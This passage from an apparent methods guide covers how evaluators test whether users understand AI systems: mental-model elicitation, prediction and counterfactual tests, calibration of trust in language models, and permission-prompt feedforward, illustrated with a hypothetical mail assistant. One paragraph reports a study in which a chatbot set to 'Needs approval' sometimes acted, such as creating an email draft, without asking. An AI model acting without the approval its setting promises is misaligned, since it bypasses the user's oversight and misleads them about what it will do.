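A short, friendly permission prompt could lead readers to assume things it doesn't state. If it mentions only junk mail, for example, they may assume the permission covers only junk mail. Each question about an unstated matter therefore needs the option "The prompt doesn't tell me". An owner who picks this option has understood the prompt correctly, and the evaluator has found a fault in the prompt.

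#### What people believe before they start

Users also hold beliefs that did not come from any prompt. A language model composes its answer a piece at a time, using patterns learned in training. But when the Searchlight Institute surveyed Americans about what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Lack of exposure probably doesn't fully explain these beliefs, since a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 49% use chatbots.

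The survey answers should be read with some caution, because many chatbots now search the web before answering, so "looks it up" is partly right for some questions, and people who had never considered the matter may have picked the most familiar option. A wrong idea of how a chatbot works can be harmless to someone who only wants a recipe, but it does harm when it leads to a wrong expectation. People who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database have little reason to expect it to invent a fact or to answer the same question differently tomorrow. An owner who thinks the mail assistant follows a script may expect it to treat two similar invoices alike. An evaluator who asks about such beliefs first can later tell which errors came from the product and which came from what the owner already believed.

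#### Ratings, test scores and task success in the same people

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected all three kinds of evidence from 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard for judging whether a job-recommendation algorithm treats groups of candidates fairly. The dashboard combines four measures into one score. One measure, the impact ratio, is the rate at which a group gets vacancy suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If 7.5% of women and 10% of men get a suggestion, the ratio for women is 0.75.

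The researchers wrote their own test of understanding because no validated one existed for such a tool. Factual questions made up 16% of the marks, predictions about the dashboard 36%, and explanations in the participant's own words 48%. Participants took the test before and after three tasks that lasted about 17 minutes on average. The median score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%.

After the tasks, participants also rated their own understanding on four statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues. The table gives the correlations.

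| Measure | Correlation with rated understanding | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| Test score after the tasks | 0.26 | – |
| Earlier familiarity with fairness measures | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Earlier familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Mental effort and strain | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Participants felt they understood the dashboard when its contents looked familiar and felt lost when the work was tiring, but neither feeling had much to do with their scores. Their opinions about particular pages were also unreliable. Seven participants named the page with a causal diagram as the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for its intended task, and two others could not read the diagram correctly.

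Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen, such as age. Of the rest, 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute instead of the group, and 14 were wrong. Time spent on the task predicted who would succeed, but test scores and ratings did not. Verheyden and colleagues explain this by the design, which shows at a glance which groups score worst. A participant could find the right answer without knowing what the numbers meant.

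#### Why multiple choice inflates scores

The FairAware test had two questions on what an impact ratio means. The first was multiple choice, with four possible meanings of a ratio of 0.75 and an "I don't know" option. In the second, participants explained the term in their own words, with the first question and its options still on the screen. Before the tasks, 40 of the 70 participants chose the right meaning, but 16 of those 40 scored zero for their explanation, even though they could get half a mark just for writing that the measure concerns groups.

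Guessing explains part of the difference. If R people answer correctly, W answer wrongly, and each question has k options apart from "I don't know", the usual correction assumes that everyone who did not know picked at random:

Estimated number who knew = R − W/(k − 1)

Twenty-six people chose a wrong meaning and 4 chose "I don't know", so the estimate is 40 − 26/3, or about 31 people. That is close to the 29 who earned full marks for their explanation, but 11 of those 29 had not chosen the right meaning in the multiple-choice question. The correction gives a fair idea of how many people in a group know something, but it can't identify them.

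Written answers have the opposite bias, because people may know more than they write. Some participants wrote very little, and one explained a choice with "because it is very clear". The true level of understanding probably lies between the written and multiple-choice results, so an evaluator who can use only multiple choice should treat the score as an upper estimate. The wrong options also need to be plausible. People can rule out an option like "your neighbour's folders" without knowing that the right answer is "every folder".

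### Users' own descriptions

Open questions can reveal beliefs that the evaluator didn't think to list as options. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven ways to draw out a user's mental model, five of which suit the mail assistant.

| Method | What the owner does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Voices thoughts while using the assistant | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
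| Interview after the task | Answers questions about what just happened | Results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill |
| Teach-back | Explains the assistant as if teaching someone | Explaining can improve the owner's understanding |
| Diagram | Draws the parts and how they affect one another | Drawing takes time |
| Fault-finding | Points out what is wrong in an explanation | The evaluator has to plant the faults |

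The question "Did you know that this covers your archive?" gives away the answer, so an interviewer can ask "Which mail can it delete now?" instead. Teach-back also teaches owners, so it should come after any test of what they learned from the product alone.

To score a user's description, the evaluator breaks it into simple claims and compares them with a reference account. *Measures for explainable AI* demonstrates this with an expert's explanation of cruise control. The explanation contains ten concepts, such as the car's speed, and six complete claims, such as that the control unit calculates that speed. The share of the expert's claims that also appear in the user's description suggests how complete the user's mental model is.

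Suppose an owner describes "Always allow" like this: "It stops asking me and just deletes things from now on. If it gets one wrong, I can always fetch it back." The audit provides the account to compare this description against.

| What the audit found | The owner's description |
|---|---|
| The assistant deletes without asking | Stated |
| The permission applies to later messages | Stated |
| It covers every folder | Missing |
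| It lasts until the owner withdraws it | Missing |
| Mail is lost once the assistant empties the bin | Contradicted |

The owner has given two of the five claims, so completeness is 40%. The last three rows count the same in that figure, but they call for different responses. The owner may know about the folders but not have mentioned them, which a neutral follow-up question would settle. The belief about recovery is false and could lead the owner to lose mail, so evaluators should count contradictions separately. Verheyden and colleagues similarly deducted half a mark for incorrect statements in some answers.

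Different people may code the same words differently. "From now on" might count as a claim about later messages, about how long the permission lasts, or both. In the FairAware study, two researchers independently scored 10% of the written answers. Their agreement was 0.73 on a weighted Cohen's kappa, which they considered good enough for one of them to score the rest. With only a handful of interviews, both coders can read everything.

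How well people describe a system does not always match how well they perform with it. *Measures for explainable AI* cites an experiment by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew more adequate diagrams did not make better predictions. It also cites work by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method, but not with every participant. Ten to twelve representative participants can do the slow descriptive tasks, and if their descriptions agree with their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

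### When ratings are worth collecting

Ratings are the right evidence when the evaluator wants to know how users feel. An owner who feels lost may refuse every permission or stop using the assistant, even if they would do well in a test. The evaluator can also use low ratings to decide where to start asking questions.

Users' ratings are a poor guide for choosing between designs. Schuff and colleagues cite a teaching experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than students in passive lectures but felt they had learned less, because they mistook the effort for failure. A permission prompt that makes owners stop and choose folders might likewise get a lower rating because it takes effort, so if the team kept the higher-rated prompt, it could discard the one that taught owners more.

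Ratings become more useful beside test scores from the same people. To find participants who were over- or underconfident, Verheyden and colleagues put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted. For a seven-point rating, the calculation is:

Gap = (rating − 1)/6 − (marks earned / marks available)

An owner who gives a rating of 6 and answers four of ten questions correctly has a gap of 0.83 − 0.40, or 0.43. Another who gives a rating of 3 and answers eight correctly has a gap of −0.47. Compared with each other, the first owner is overconfident and the second underconfident. A gap of zero has no special meaning, because an owner who gives a middling rating is not claiming to know half the answers. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* warns that the step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" may not be the same size as the next step, although averaging treats all steps as equal.

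The timing of the rating also affects the gap. People tend to lower their ratings after a test, so an evaluator who wants to know how confident owners are in everyday use should collect the rating beforehand. A second rating afterwards shows whether the test changed their minds.

Asking "How sure are you?" with each factual question gives more precise results than asking for one rating of the whole product. A user who is unsure whether deleted mail can be recovered may check before pressing "Always allow", but a user who is wrongly certain that it can has no reason to. The team should therefore first fix the wording that leads to confident mistakes about permanent effects.

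## Tests of whether users can predict the system

The owner of a mail assistant may describe it fluently and still be surprised by what it deletes. An evaluator can test whether the owner can predict its behavior by showing them new messages, asking what the assistant will do with each one, and comparing the answers with what it does. This test doesn't require anyone to judge how complete the owner's description is.

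### How the two tests work

A forward simulation test of the mail assistant might run like this:

1. The evaluator runs the assistant on a set of messages and records its decisions.
2. Owners practise on some of these messages. They predict each decision and then see the real one, so they can correct their ideas.
3. The evaluator shows them different messages and withholds the decisions.
4. For every message, owners answer "delete" or "keep". The instructions stress that the question is what the assistant will do, which may differ from what it should do.
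5. The evaluator counts the matches.

With N predictions, where pᵢ is the owner's prediction for message i and yᵢ is the assistant's decision, the score is:

Forward accuracy = (number of messages where pᵢ = yᵢ) / N

Owners have to answer every item. If they could skip some, cautious owners would answer only the easy ones and score well.

In counterfactual simulation, the evaluator shows the owner a message and what the assistant did with it, such as deleting a water bill, and asks for an edit that would make the assistant keep the message. The evaluator then runs the assistant on the edited message.

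Counterfactual accuracy = (edits that change the decision as intended) / (all edits)

This test needs a limit on the edits, because an owner who is allowed to rewrite the bill as a letter from a friend could pass without knowing anything about the assistant. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) let participants change only one attribute of each case.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether showing a reason beside each deletion helps owners predict later ones. A hundred owners practise on the same messages and see the same decisions. A randomly chosen half also see the reasons, and the rest are the control group. Both groups then predict the decisions for 40 new messages without seeing any reasons, because a reason such as "You never open mail from this sender" would reveal the decision.

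If the assistant correctly decides which mail to delete 95% of the time, an owner who assumes it is always right will correctly predict about 95% of its decisions on randomly chosen mail. To do this, the owner only needs to judge which messages are junk. The evaluator therefore picks ten messages that the assistant rightly deleted, ten it wrongly deleted, ten it rightly kept and ten it wrongly kept. An owner who assumes the assistant is always right now scores 20 out of 40, the same as one who assumes it always deletes or, on average, one who tosses a coin.

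The evaluator then corrects for guessing, as with multiple-choice answers, by rescaling the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

Corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table gives invented averages for the two groups.

| Group | Correct where the assistant was right (of 20) | Correct where it was wrong (of 20) | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw reasons | 18 | 11 | 72.5% | 0.45 |
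| Control | 18 | 6 | 60.0% | 0.20 |

The control group beat chance because people learn from examples alone. Without that group, the evaluator would have attributed the whole 0.45 to the reasons, when they added 0.25. All the benefit comes from messages the assistant got wrong, the ones an owner most needs to foresee.

The evaluator would have missed this with a random sample of everyday mail. If 95% of the decisions are right, the same owners would score 88.3% with reasons and 87.0% without, and a test of this size could not reliably detect a gap that small. Baer and colleagues calculated that their own prediction experiment, with 50 people per group, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points.

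The everyday figures are still worth reporting because they show that the assistant would surprise owners in both groups on roughly one message in eight. The balanced score measures how much owners know about the assistant in particular.

In counterfactual tests, the success rate from guessing is rarely 50%. The evaluator can estimate it by making random edits of the permitted kind and counting how many change the decision. If 15% of random edits change the decision and users succeed with 40% of theirs, the score corrected for guessing is (0.40 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 0.29.

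### What partly wrong explanations do to predictions

In early experiments, explanations often did little to help people predict what a system would do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study, with 1,150 participants, of explanations that highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. Their benefit varied widely across three realistic scenarios. Baer and colleagues add that Colin's team found no clear link between an explanation's correctness score and how well people predicted. For some sets of images, people predicted worse with the more correct explanations.

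Those explanations also differed in appearance and complexity, so correctness may not have caused the difference in results. Baer and colleagues varied only correctness in their own experiment. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A line was in class A if it had a peak in a particular stretch, and in class B if it had a valley there. The stretch moved from line to line, and the rest of each line had bumps of similar size, so people could not easily pick out the important stretch by eye.

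A coloured overlay showed participants where to look, but not which class followed. The researchers used no real AI and fixed the answers themselves, so they could control how much of the overlay covered the right stretch: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

| Correctness of the overlay | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the right rule |
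|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It did not drop meaningfully further between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They took this to mean that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

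The word "threshold" may overstate the result. Users' accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the correctness of the explanations dropped from 100% to 85%, and by 8.1 points when it dropped from 85% to 70%, which looks much like a steady decline. Accuracy then leveled off near .50, the score expected from guessing. The experiment does show that an explanation can be 70% correct and still leave most people guessing.

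#### Could they have guessed?

Few people in the 100% group scored near its average of .690. Some did very well, while others stayed near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right. Someone tossing a coin for each line would do that about 0.6% of the time, so luck would account for fewer than one such score among 51 people.

It is less clear what the 23 good predictors had learned. Of these, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the last 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since wavy lines are hard to describe. Others may have learned to match the shape under the overlay to a class without correctly understanding how the AI decided, a skill that works only while the overlay is there.

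Knowing the rule did not guarantee good predictions either. In the 85% group, 17 people described it correctly, but only 8 of them scored at least 16 out of 20. The other 9 may have known what to look for while the overlay pointed them slightly to one side of it.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their prediction scores. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed, although that group predicted barely better than chance. Ratings tracked accuracy only when the overlay was fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. Evaluators therefore have the least reason to rely on ratings when they suspect that an explanation is faulty.

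Every group in this experiment saw an overlay, so it is unclear whether the poor overlays merely failed to help or drew people away from the right place. A group with no overlay would have shown which.

### Rules, weights and mental shortcuts

An evaluator can hide the explanation for some test items to find out whether users have learned from it or are only reading it off the screen. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did this when they compared two common forms of explanation, rules and weights. Rules form a small decision tree, which users follow from one threshold to the next. With weights, users multiply each attribute by a number and add up the results.

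The 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. The researchers renamed the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could use what they knew about poisonous mushrooms. Half the test cases belonged to each type. After 40 forward trials with feedback, participants did 40 counterfactual trials, in which they changed one attribute to try to flip the AI's decision. The table shows comparisons in which one form did clearly better.

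| Test | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Forward, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People who had rules did well while they could see them, but their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both wine and mushrooms once the rules were hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A design team that tested only with the explanation on screen might choose rules for the mail assistant, even though its owner will usually predict from memory.

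Participants did worse at changing the AI's decision than at predicting it, but by less than the percentages suggest. Someone guessing would score 50% in the forward test and probably much less in the counterfactual one. Everyone also did the counterfactual trials second, without learning whether their edits had worked. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed the screening questions, so a broader group of users might well do worse.

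#### A model of how users reason

To help explain these answers, the researchers also interviewed 24 students, who thought aloud while doing both tasks. The researchers identified seven strategies. With weights, for example, some students did rough arithmetic, while others remembered that a high value of one attribute pointed to Type 1. With rules, they traced a path through the tree, sometimes with the wrong threshold in mind.

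Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a computer model of a user. It has a memory in which pieces of an explanation are easier to recall if the user has needed them often or recently. When the evidence for an answer is weak, the simulated user takes longer and makes more mistakes. The model chooses a strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes:

Value = chance of a right answer − γ × expected time

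Here γ is how much a second matters to that person. Suppose careful arithmetic gives the right answer 80% of the time in 11 seconds, a quick impression gives it 74% of the time in 5 seconds, and γ is 0.02. The arithmetic then has a value of 0.58 and the impression 0.64, so this user goes with the impression. A more patient user with a γ of 0.005 would do the arithmetic.

Across twelve conditions, the simulated users' average accuracy was typically within about two percentage points of real people's in the forward test and within about five or six in the counterfactual test. The researchers had tuned the model to the same participants, so this good fit doesn't show that the model can predict how new users will handle a new explanation. They recommend using it to spot likely misreadings before a user study, not to replace one.

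In the counterfactual test, people sometimes repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case. The model estimates that people who had rules did this in about 43% of trials, and it was the least accurate strategy in the model. Similarly, a mail assistant's owner who once rescued a newsletter by adding its sender to the address book might try the same with a water bill that the assistant deleted because of the word "offer". The test messages should need different remedies, because if they all have the same one, the evaluator will mistake this habit for understanding.

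### Do the results carry over to chatbots?

Tasks involving wavy lines or wines with six attributes are very different from using a product that reads and writes ordinary language. Researchers use such tasks to limit the role of prior knowledge, which can help people predict a chatbot's answers without understanding how it works.

In Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer questions related to ones it had already answered. When they could see its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

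Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again. Even so, the explanations evidently made people much more confident without making them much better at predicting. The abstract somewhat overstates the benefit to people when it reports that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for them as well as for the language models that acted as judges.

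Results varied widely by type of question. When the related question changed only a quantity word, such as "all" to "some", people were already right 82% of the time and had little room to improve. When it changed an assumption behind the original question, they scored 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than a coin toss.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Persuasive details misled some volunteers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

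Here, as in the artificial tasks, explanations helped some people predict the system better and gave others unjustified confidence. The exact percentages probably won't apply elsewhere, because they depend on the questions, the model and what people already know.

Hong and Roth's questions also had only two possible answers. An evaluator can likewise ask users whether the assistant will delete or keep a message. Nobody could predict every word of a draft reply, so for drafts the evaluator can ask about features that are easy to check, such as whether the assistant will accept an invitation or mention a price.

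### Knowing when a language model will be right

Users often need to predict only whether the system will get a task right, which is simpler than predicting the output itself. An owner who expects the assistant to misjudge tax letters can handle those letters personally without knowing exactly what it would do with them.

#### What people expect before they have evidence

People tend to start with high expectations of AI systems. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many a partner, either another person or an AI system, had answered correctly. Among participants who received no feedback, those with an AI partner credited it with an average of 3.0 more correct answers than themselves, compared with 0.8 more among those with a human partner.

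Other participants learned the true scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but at the end they still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. The AI systems in this study are obsolete, so the size of the overestimate may have changed. Because expectations shift with feedback, an evaluator who tests owners on their first day should test them again after a few weeks.

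#### What people infer from one answer

Users infer how an assistant will handle other messages from seeing it handle one, since few receive a score after every set of tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

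For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about how it would answer the other. The changes that did occur followed a pattern, and the researchers trained BERT, a small older language model, to predict them. By its estimates, a wrong answer is more likely to change people's expectations than a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question also makes people doubt the model on harder questions, but a right answer to an easy question does little to reassure them.

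These inferences from one answer to another are more accurate about other people than about language models. For example, Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly. Participants who saw that answer became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got the question wrong.

The paper shows that a more capable system can do worse in use. Suppose assistant A handles only newsletters correctly, and its owner soon learns to give it nothing else. Assistant B handles newsletters and legal letters correctly but not invoices. Its owner sees it handle a legal letter, assumes that invoices must be easier, and gives it everything. With 100 newsletters, 20 legal letters and 30 invoices, A gets all 100 of its messages right, while B gets 120 of 150 right, or 80%.

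Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when people would use a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It matched worst when they required 99%, which suggests that its good answers made people too sure of it. The 99% result is weak evidence, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the scores relied on BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

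#### Judging an answer after reading it

Users might be better at predicting whether a model is right once they can read its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

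The researchers scored these estimates for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether confidence matches the success rate. If someone is 90% confident in each of ten answers and six are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

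A tester needs to measure both a person's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 55% of the time, a person who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are right.

When participants read the models' normal explanations, their AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were correct.

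Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only about half of them correctly. People who based their expectations on easier, everyday questions would look overconfident in such a test. This affects the AUC less, because it compares answers within the test.

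Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved on both measures. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, because a person can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

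#### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to tell users in advance what the system is bad at. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) revisited an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, in which such lessons had not made people more accurate at answering questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the model will fail and still be unable to answer the question alone. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each question, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again.

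Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting the model's failures after the lesson. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Participants answered the same questions before and after the lesson, no comparison group took the test twice without it, and the researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends after a pilot with paid online workers went badly.

The lesson also lowered accuracy on some topics, from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions the descriptions did not fit. A warning on the mail assistant's screen could mislead users in the same way, so the evaluator should include messages that resemble the problem cases but that the assistant handles well.

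Stringham and colleagues suggest two figures for deciding which weaknesses deserve a warning. Suppose the assistant misjudges 40 of 1,000 test messages, and 24 of those 40 are invoices from shops that also send adverts. It judges another 36 such invoices correctly.

- Coverage is the share of all errors that the pattern accounts for: 24/40, or 60%.
- The error ratio compares wrong with right decisions inside the pattern: 24/36, or 0.67.

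The researchers treated a ratio of 0.5 as high enough to teach, meaning the system is wrong at least one time in three. A warning about these invoices would meet that standard and address most of the errors. The right cut-off depends on the stakes and should be far lower for permanent deletion.

Having the assistant forecast its own success would be simpler. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a test of this on 1,140 programming tasks, with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. The models made these forecasts without reasoning first. An assistant's statement that it is 90% sure may therefore help an owner decide which messages to check first, but it isn't a reliable sign that nine in ten such decisions will be right.

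### When the same message can get different decisions

The discussion so far assumes that each test item has one right answer. Because a language model's outputs are partly random, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a model's performance on a question as a success rate, the probability that it will answer correctly. The paper also reports that the questions that are difficult for a model differ systematically from those people consider difficult, so intuition is a poor guide to that rate.

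Suppose the mail assistant deletes a certain newsletter in 70% of runs. On a test made up of such messages, even an owner who knows this rate exactly can expect to score at most 70%, by always answering "delete". An evaluator should work out this ceiling before concluding that owners understand too little. For a message with deletion rate r, the ceiling is the larger of r and 1 − r. The ceiling for the whole test is the average of these values over all its messages.

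A better test asks for the rate. The evaluator can say, "Imagine 100 runs on this message. How many would end in deletion?" and ask for a range that the owner is 80% sure contains the answer. Counting how often the range is correct isn't enough, because "between 0 and 100" is always correct. A standard score, in which lower is better, charges for width as well as for misses:

Score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which it misses

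The 10 is calculated from the 80% as 2/(1 − 0.8). With this value, owners get their best score on average by giving an honest range. If the measured rate is 70%, three owners might score as follows.

| Owner's range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 85 to 95 | 10 | 15 | 160 |

The last owner rightly scores worst, because their answer was both precise and wrong. The evaluator needs many runs to score these answers. Seven deletions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%, while 70 in 100 narrow the range to between about 60% and 78%.

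Owners who find ranges difficult can choose between "never deletes it", "sometimes deletes it" and "always deletes it", as long as the evaluator decides beforehand which rates count as "sometimes". This simpler question is also better for mail that the owner must not lose. If the assistant deletes 3% of tax letters, "keep" is the right single prediction for each letter, so an owner who gives it will pass the test but may still lose a letter. The evaluator has to run the assistant on 99 tax letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

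## Tests of whether users know what their own actions will do

An owner can correctly predict nine in ten of an email assistant's deletions and still not know what pressing "Always allow" will do. A prediction test varies the emails but keeps the assistant the same, whereas pressing the button changes what the assistant is allowed to do from then on. Evaluators therefore also need to ask owners what they expect pressing the button to do.

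### Feedforward

*Crossing the Bridge over Norman's Gulf of Execution* (Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes feedforward, which tells users in advance what an action will do, from perceived affordances, which are visible hints that an action is possible. On the iPhone's old lock screen, the arrow on the slider showed people that they could slide it, and the words "slide to unlock" were feedforward because they told people what sliding would do.

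Vermeulen and colleagues also describe how feedforward fails. It is hidden when nothing shows what a control does, as with an unlabelled button, and false when the label is wrong. "Always allow" is harder to classify because the label correctly suggests that the questions will stop but hides that the permission covers the archive.

Agents provide feedforward in several forms, and each can leave something out.

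| Form | What the owner of the mail assistant sees | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The reply exactly as it will go out | That nobody can recall it |
| Plan | "Find newsletters older than a year, then delete them" | Which messages count as newsletters |
| Dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing | A list of the 212 messages that would go | Mail that has not arrived yet |
| Permission prompt | "Delete 12 messages?" | What pressing "Always allow" adds |

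In *Feedforward in Generative AI*, Min and Xia (2025) propose a chatbot that shows an outline of its answer while the user is still typing, and a web agent that marks where it will click next. They offer these as ideas for discussion and did not test them with users.

Released products often show less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most informative displays are for file edits and whole plans, while most approval prompts show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

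Interfaces sometimes give false feedforward. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Under a setting called "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, for example when it created an email draft. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be asked every time. Settings like these change often, but a user who relied on the label at the time would have wrongly expected Claude to ask before every action.

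### The consequence test

An evaluator can test whether mailbox owners know what a control does by asking them to predict its effects and then comparing their predictions with what happens. The test needs a copy of the mailbox so that nobody loses real mail.

1. The evaluator shows the control where it normally appears, with everything the product displays around it.
2. Before pressing it, the owner says what will change now, what will change later, who or what it will affect, and whether they can undo it. The owner also says how sure they are of each answer.
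3. The owner presses the control, and the evaluator feeds several weeks of mail through the copy.
4. The evaluator compares each answer with what happened.

The questions have to be open, so that they don't give away the answers. The table shows invented results for "Always allow".

| Question | The owner's forecast | What happened in the copy | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will change now? | "Those 12 junk messages will go." | They went. | Right |
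| What will change later? | "It will delete junk without asking." | It deleted 340 messages, 31 of which were not junk. | Partly right |
| Who or what will it affect? | "Only my junk folder." | It deleted mail from every folder, including one that a colleague shares. | Wrong |
| Can you undo it? | "Yes, from the bin." | The owner could withdraw the permission, but not recover mail after the assistant emptied the bin. | Partly right |

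The most useful result here is that the owner is right about the present but wrong about how far the action's effects extend. An average score would hide this, so the evaluator should report the results for each question separately, with a separate list of confident wrong answers about undoing the action.

The evaluator should also ask the owner to try undoing both the permission and its effects. Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, users could not withdraw it within that session. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user went back, and few users would predict this from a permission prompt.

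"Show fewer like this" needs a different test format because its effect is that some mail doesn't appear. The evaluator can show owners 30 messages that will arrive next month and ask which ones pressing the button will hide. The evaluator finds the right answers by comparing paired mailboxes, as in an audit of the button. Suppose pressing it hides ten messages, and the owner marks eight, six of them correctly. The owner has foreseen 60% of the effect, and the evaluator should look at the four hidden messages the owner missed. If they are all invoices, the button needs a warning about invoices.

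A comparison group should see the same control with different wording, or with no preview. Each owner should test only one version, because anyone who has already seen the archive emptied will predict the result very well the second time.

### Whether plans and previews improve forecasts

People like to see what an agent is about to do. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent, and nearly all of them were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who wanted no interruptions while the agent searched for files still wanted to confirm before it sent anything.

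It is less clear that plans help people foresee what will happen. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan two new features for a bookmarking app with coding agents. The developers planned one feature in the agent's ordinary plan mode, where it writes a plan before changing any code, and the other with Waypoint, which highlights the agent's assumptions and lets the developer comment on individual parts of the plan. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

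A quiz from memory showed no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real improvement because it had only three questions, two of them about the existing code rather than the plan. The developers were still more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan unaided, at 3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale. The quiz can't establish whether that greater willingness was justified.

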